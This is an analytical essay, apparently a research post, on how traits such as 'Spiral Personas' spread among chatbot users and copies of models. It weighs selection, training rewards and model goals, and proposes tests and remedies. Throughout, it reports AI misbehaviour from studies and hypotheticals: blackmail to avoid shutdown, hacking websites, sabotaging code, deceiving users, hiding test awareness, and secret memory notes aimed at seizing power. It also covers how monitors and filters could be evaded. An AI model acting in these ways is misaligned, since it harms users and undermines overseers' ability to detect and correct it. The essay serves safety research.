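A developer can test whether training rewarded a pattern by comparing the scores of answers to the same task with and without it, as OpenAI did for goblins, or by removing the pattern from a single answer and scoring it again. The second method is stricter because nothing else differs between the two versions. Searching the training data is less conclusive, because exact searches miss paraphrases and a common pattern will be in the data whether or not it influenced the model. People outside the company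 can give the same prompts to successive versions of a model. A sudden increase in the pattern suggests that something in training changed, but does not show whether it was a reward.

The search for human authors should cover the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide companies spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence ChatGPT and Google. Someone who saw only a chatbot's answers might attribute any bias toward peptides to its training.

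Instructions from owners can be harder to find. Gizmodo's *Players of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion* describes the Cult of the Signal, a religion that appeared among AI agents in an online game. The agents' owners could take part as "observers and coaches", so a log of the agents' messages wouldn't be enough to show who came up with the religion. An investigator would also need to see what the owners had told their agents.

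### What the tests show about Spiral Personas

Production bias has the most support. Lopez got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, whose training data ended before the wave, and CivAI says that GPT-4o takes up the themes without a seed prompt and with little encouragement. But in a discussion of GPT-4o, a LessWrong user reported running about 30 open-ended conversations between copies of a model and seeing no spiral personas. That result is compatible with a rate as high as one in ten. If the rate were one in 1.6 million, as Lopez's rough estimates of chats and public cases imply, an investigator would need nearly five million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The most useful missing figure is how often the persona appeared in ordinary conversations before and after the update of 27 March 2025.

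One case doesn't fit the idea that the update to GPT-4o started everything. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* mentions a man who seems to have used only DeepSeek, beginning at the start of April. The update can't have caused this directly, but he might have got the idea from other people's posts, or the date might be a coincidence. Lopez considers the case unusual in other ways too.

The evidence for selection is much weaker. Users copied seeds, and some seeds worked, so selection was possible. But many accounts got little engagement, as Brinsa notes, and the lack of distinct strains counts against strong selection by Douglas's own standard. Nobody seems to have measured whether widely copied seeds differ from rarely copied ones. If selection made the personas better at spreading, requests to post should be more common in widely copied seeds than in rarely copied ones or in fresh GPT-4o conversations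 about awakening.

A similar comparison could explain why so many personas used the word "ache". Lopez wanted to find out whether they had arrived at it separately or copied it. An investigator could count how often the word appears in GPT-4o's conversations with users who had never seen another persona's posts. If it were just as common there, copying would not be needed to explain it.

Drift probably doesn't explain the spirals themselves, because the same imagery appeared in many apparently unconnected accounts. It could still explain why some seeds became better known than others or why particular symbols caught on. To test this, an investigator would need dated counts of every seed, including those that disappeared, and an estimate of how many users passed each one on.

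Lopez distinguished "emergent parasites", which happen to behave in ways that spread them, from "agentic" ones, which do so deliberately. Part of the post's evidence for the agentic kind is that people with very different interests posted about the same themes, apparently without copying one another, but production bias also predicts this. Lopez also found personas that opposed Spiralism, but thought these personas were reflecting their users' views, which suggests that the user had more influence than any goal the personas shared. None of this evidence shows whether a persona would change its approach if seeds stopped working. Testing that would require running the within-conversation experiment with GPT-4o voicing a spiral persona.

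A reader of *Persona Parasitology* proposed a training reward as the cause. Mystical conversations keep some people engaged, so a model trained to get upvotes or keep users talking could learn to steer receptive users towards mysticism. The reader's main evidence was that new cases seemed to stop appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. This suggests that something about GPT-4o was responsible, but a bias from its training text would also have disappeared with the model. OpenAI's disclosure about user ratings concerns the late April update, which came after the wave had begun. To test the reader's theory, the company would have to compare the reward scores of mystical and plain answers to the same messages, using records from before 27 March.

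Human authorship explains some of the spread but probably not the shared themes. According to Lopez, people and their personas deliberately designed and tested seeds to bring out more personas. But users who thought that others had stolen their ideas are unlikely to have knowingly copied those ideas. Lopez rarely saw the first messages of a conversation, so it is unclear how many users had asked for an awakened AI. Reading those messages and tracing the earliest seeds to their authors would help show how much human authorship explains.

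On this evidence, GPT-4o's own tendencies probably started most cases, and users then deliberately spread some of the personas. Selection among seeds may also have contributed, but how much is unknown. Whether the model itself had a goal has not been tested.

### The least an investigator would need

To do better with the next such case, an investigator would need to run new conversations, using the same prompts, with the versions of the model from before and after the pattern began to rise. If the pattern rose from one to two in every 1,000 conversations, about 23,500 conversations with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. A more common pattern would need fewer conversations.

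The investigator would also need a dated sample of texts with and without the pattern, including ones that nobody copied. They should record each text's source, number of copies and, where possible, the prompt and the person behind it. Without such records, they could at least survey new users about what they had seen before their persona appeared. This would help separate selection, drift and human authorship.

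Neither set of data would settle whether the model has a goal. To test that, the investigator would have to repeat the same conversations, changing only what the model believes about which texts spread, and include the controls for hints. To test whether training rewarded the pattern, the investigator would need the developer's scores for answers that differ only in whether they contain it.

Outsiders can collect everything except those scores, if they start while the old version of the model is still available and before users delete their posts.

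## What the diagnosis changes for AI alignment

The right remedy depends on why a pattern spread, because a change that works for one cause can have no effect on another.

| Cause | Remedy | What the remedy may leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level goal | Retrain or replace the model | Copies already in circulation |
| Training reward | Correct the score and retrain | Old answers stored as training examples |
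| Production bias | Train the model out of the habit | Copies that readers keep reposting |
| Population-level selection | Filter training data, change memory features, slow resharing | A goal in the model |
| Drift | Usually none, but keep counting | An advantage too weak to show up yet |
| Human authorship | Act against the people or accounts responsible | Copies that other people have since made |

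Suppose a company decides that the imaginary forum's chatbot is trying to spread its words, and on day 100 retrains it never to write "pass this on". Only 1% of the chatbot's new replies had contained the line, and now none do. But the next day's forum consists of reposts, and more than 99% of them still contain it. The company might conclude that the chatbot's goal had survived retraining and spend months looking for it.

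Filtering the copies would work much better. Posts with the line get 1.1 times as many reposts as others, so moderators could cancel the advantage by deleting one in eleven of those posts each day before anyone reposted them. If they deleted one in five, the line would fall from 99% of posts to 1% in about 72 days. Slowing down reposts would only delay the spread. If readers could repost only every second day, the line would have the same advantage in each round and would fill the forum in 200 days instead of 100.

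Now suppose the chatbot does aim to spread its words and can see what the moderators delete. It stops asking for reposts and writes touching stories that people share anyway. The moderators see that "pass this on" has disappeared and think they have succeeded. They would learn more by counting how often readers repost the chatbot's replies, whatever the wording. To remove the aim, the company would have to retrain or replace the model.

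If a training reward is causing the pattern, filtering web data achieves little while that reward remains in place. Correcting the reward may not be enough either. In the goblin case, OpenAI also had to filter its training data, which included old answers that showed the pattern.

Retraining can also counter selection if models do the copying. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to self-replication whatever a message contained. Even a search for harmless action messages that would spread among Sonnet agents failed. Developers can also change the software around the model. Messages spread mainly through the character file that agents load when they restart, so developers could stop agents from editing that file or put a warning in it.

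In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas suggests that companies counter Spiral Personas by filtering Spiralist text out of training data. This would close only one route by which the personas spread, and the filter might have to be very thorough, because Douglas cites research on data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) in which the number of examples needed did not grow with the size of the dataset.

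Douglas also suggests changing chatbots' memory and their readiness to adopt personas that users describe. The argument for changing memory is that the cases were concentrated in GPT-4o after its memory update. But according to Lopez, the rise had probably begun before that update, so removing the feature might have made existing personas harder to maintain without preventing many new ones. Another reader blamed training for the personas and called the seeds and the messages between AIs "window-dressing". If that reader is right, filtering out the seeds and messages would do little, and the company should change what it rewards in training.

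Some remedies could do harm. Douglas thinks stripping models of all personality would be sad, and expects that training them to deny more firmly that they have a persona would mostly fail and might backfire. Douglas would prefer to help personas that are good for their users outcompete the others, but admits that these personas may be hard to tell from ones that only seem good.

### What a persona's sincerity can show

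Suppose a user asks a persona whether it means harm, and it replies that it wants only friendship and to go on existing. Douglas argues that the persona could be sincere and the pattern behind it could still be harmful. Users copy the seed prompt, whatever the persona intends. If gentle personas get more users to post their seeds, those seeds will become common, even if the personas also lead users to neglect their friends. Douglas compares this to cultural movements, which can benefit from their members' real anguish about problems that don't exist.

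Selection by users limits what we can learn from interviewing a persona. Suppose 5% of the personas that a chatbot produces say they fear deletion, and users pass these on twice as often as the others. After five rounds of copying, about 63% of the personas in circulation will say they fear deletion, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. An interviewer who talked only to personas that users had shared would greatly overestimate how often the chatbot expresses this fear. Interviewing the chatbot without a seed prompt would avoid that error, but neither percentage would show whether the chatbot feels anything.

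Douglas doesn't conclude that we can ignore what personas say. A persona can make a good argument regardless of why that persona became common, and selection might even favour personas that really suffer. Douglas's point is that a persona's good intentions, even if real, are not a reason to be less cautious.

One reader disagreed, thinking that a persona that knew it was part of a parasite would have an advantage because it could plan how to spread and pretend to care about its user. That seems possible for a capable model, but if companies become good at detecting deception, personas that mean well and happen to spread will survive screening more often than personas that lie.

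Interviews also miss what a model doesn't put into words. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports on tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In about 29% of transcripts, tools for examining the model's internal activity indicated that it suspected a test, although it didn't say so in its written reasoning.

### Values that spread after release

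Tests before release are also limited because they happen before a model has done most of its work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, points out that some behaviours appear only over time and that short tests may miss them.

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 piece from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how this could become dangerous. It imagines an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems but usually does little about it. Occasionally, the AI writes a note in its long-term memory encouraging later sessions to improve AI welfare in secret. Over time, this rare tendency could become a lasting value, strong enough to motivate the AI to try to take power over the company.

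If one session in 100,000 wrote such a note, a test of 10,000 sessions would have about a 10% chance of including one, while ten million sessions of ordinary use would produce about 100. A bigger test would help, but the danger may come from a long series of notes, written by sessions that had read earlier ones. Developers can fill a test model's memory with invented notes, but they can't easily reproduce months of selection among real ones.

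Redwood Research argues that values concerned with long-term influence are especially likely to spread because they give a model a reason to pass them on. The mind virus experiments only partly support this. Some messages kept spreading after their ideology had faded, so the habit of passing something on can outlast the value that started it. Notes also compete to be copied, and one that helps with today's task may get copied more often than one about gaining power in the future, so shortcuts and ways of cheating may well spread first.

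Redwood Research's countermeasures take advantage of the model starting out mostly aligned. Its developer can ask it to invent harmful notes and test whether they spread, or to look through real memories for signs of a problem. The model may not report a note that it has come to agree with, so the developer should also look for notes that the model mentions unusually often across sessions. Other proposals are to repeat safety tests during use, keep memories in readable text, divide them into separate stores and erase them from time to time. A copy of the model with no access to the memories could also monitor the other copies, although it might lack the context to recognise a bad action.

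In 2025, Redwood Research called the risk speculative because there were no clear examples and it was uncertain what kind of memory would carry the values. Its 2026 follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls such spread the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future. A model that became hostile only after testing would not have had to hide its hostility from testers, as a model that was hostile from the start would.

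The follow-up cites Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X. This suggests that a trait can spread during use, but because Grok displayed the trait in public, the case is weak evidence that a hidden goal could spread unnoticed.

Redwood Research looked at reports from five AI companies and found that only Anthropic's discussed this risk for a particular model. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that copies of the model can influence one another mainly through text that employees or automated systems monitor, so someone would probably notice if a harmful plan reached hundreds of copies within a few days. Redwood Research largely agreed about Mythos Preview, but expected later models to be better at avoiding notice.

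The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic can rely on noticing problems. In three incidents, models under evaluation had unintended internet access and hacked real websites, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Because these incidents happened in evaluations, they are only indirect evidence about how well the company monitors everyday work. But the amount of text to monitor is also growing. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production codebases. Later sessions may read and continue that code.

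### Did the model scheme, or did it follow instructions?

Redwood Research worries that developers will miss a real goal, while Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry that researchers are reporting goals without good evidence. Their 2025 paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, reviews claims that AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals people don't want them to have.

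They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which became a famous example of an ape combining words. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

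Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in mental terms that the results don't justify. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get past a test designed to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and had to browse the web for the model because it couldn't.

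In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest replacing a frightening scenario with a dull one. If a model wavers between finishing its work and obeying an order to shut down, researchers could check whether it also wavers when someone tells it to recommend one dessert but says another is better. If it does, conflicting instructions may explain both results.

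A model has been compared to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. This comparison is a good reason not to infer the model's goals from one persona. It is less reassuring if the model has real tools, since a model that plays a gangster while controlling a company's email can do real damage. It can also make sense to say that a persona has a goal that the model lacks in other roles.

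*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains 44 real cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond what it knew it should do and deceived someone. These cases weaken the objection that such behaviour appears only in contrived scenarios. But we can't calculate how often it happens without knowing how many tasks agents completed properly.

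*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) updates one of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticised, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. It adds four kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Case studies like these show what models can do, but researchers still need control conditions to find out why they do it.

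Summerfield and colleagues argue, against some people's view, that the danger of scheming doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence for it. They are right about what to believe, but a company can still take precautions before it is sure, such as limiting a model's access to sensitive systems while researchers run the missing controls.

### Four objections to the selection explanation

*Models can design variations.* Biological mutations are random, but a language model can write variants to suit its readers, as one did in the mind-virus experiments. Selection can still act on designed variants. Douglas expects any one model to consider only a small share of the possible variants and to get worse feedback than a whole population of copies does. But if models write most of the successful variants, filtering old copies won't keep up with new ones, and companies will also have to change the models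 that write them.

A reader of *Persona Parasitology* argued that a capable agent could choose to act like a parasite to serve its goals. Such an agent might stop if someone persuaded it that mutual benefit was better. A population of copied texts has no preferences to change, so people would have to change which texts get copied.

*Selection can favour systems that have goals.* Another reader imagined AI agents that had to pay for their own computing power. Agents that earned money, ran more copies of themselves and gained influence over people would become more common, and companies couldn't remove these tendencies just by retraining the next version of a model. Selection would explain why such agents were common, and their goals would explain what each one did. Retraining one agent would leave the others running, and new agents with the same goals could replace it. People would therefore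 need to deal with both the agents' goals and the conditions that reward them. But selection would not favour planning over a fixed habit that gets copied just as often.

*Harm does not depend on intent.* A user can lose friends over a persona even if nothing intended that outcome. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines harm-inducing misalignment as causing expected harm, intended or not, but its main threat model for autonomous AI focuses on intentional harm. Thezvi thinks incidental harm needs more attention.

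Another problem is that the report's definition of misalignment applies to individual computations, so it can miss harm that builds up across many of them. A model's computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. On the imaginary forum, the chatbot does nothing objectionable by sometimes ending a reply with "pass this on". If that line spread and crowded out useful posts, the harm would come from thousands of acceptable replies and reposts, and a search for misaligned computations would find nothing.

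So a company shouldn't wait for proof of intent before it limits the harm. The diagnosis still affects what the company should do next, because a model with a goal may look for a way around a filter as soon as it learns the filter exists. A population of copied outputs can get around the filter only if some variant already avoids it or someone writes a new variant that does.

*"Only selection" can become unfalsifiable.* If we call a pattern fit just because it is common, nothing could count against the explanation. To avoid this, researchers have to measure fitness separately from how common the pattern is, and accept failed predictions. Douglas predicted distinct strains, but they have not appeared. A defender who now called the uniform personas one very successful strain would make the explanation harder to test.

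Evidence of selection also isn't evidence that the model lacks a goal. Models in late 2026 pursue goals over long tasks. Anthropic wrote in April that its staff often used Mythos Preview for tasks lasting hours or a day. The model occasionally ignored instructions in order to get past technical obstacles, which Anthropic considered consistent with a goal of completing the task. In a later investigation of security incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had been willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

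Claiming that a model lacked intent therefore requires evidence. In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues could appeal to the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations to ones that involve complex thought. That principle gives less support to explaining the behaviour as habit when the model can already work towards a goal for a day. But having a goal of finishing assigned work doesn't mean that a model has a goal of spreading text, so claiming that it does also requires evidence. One way to get evidence for or against that goal is to change what spreads within a conversation.
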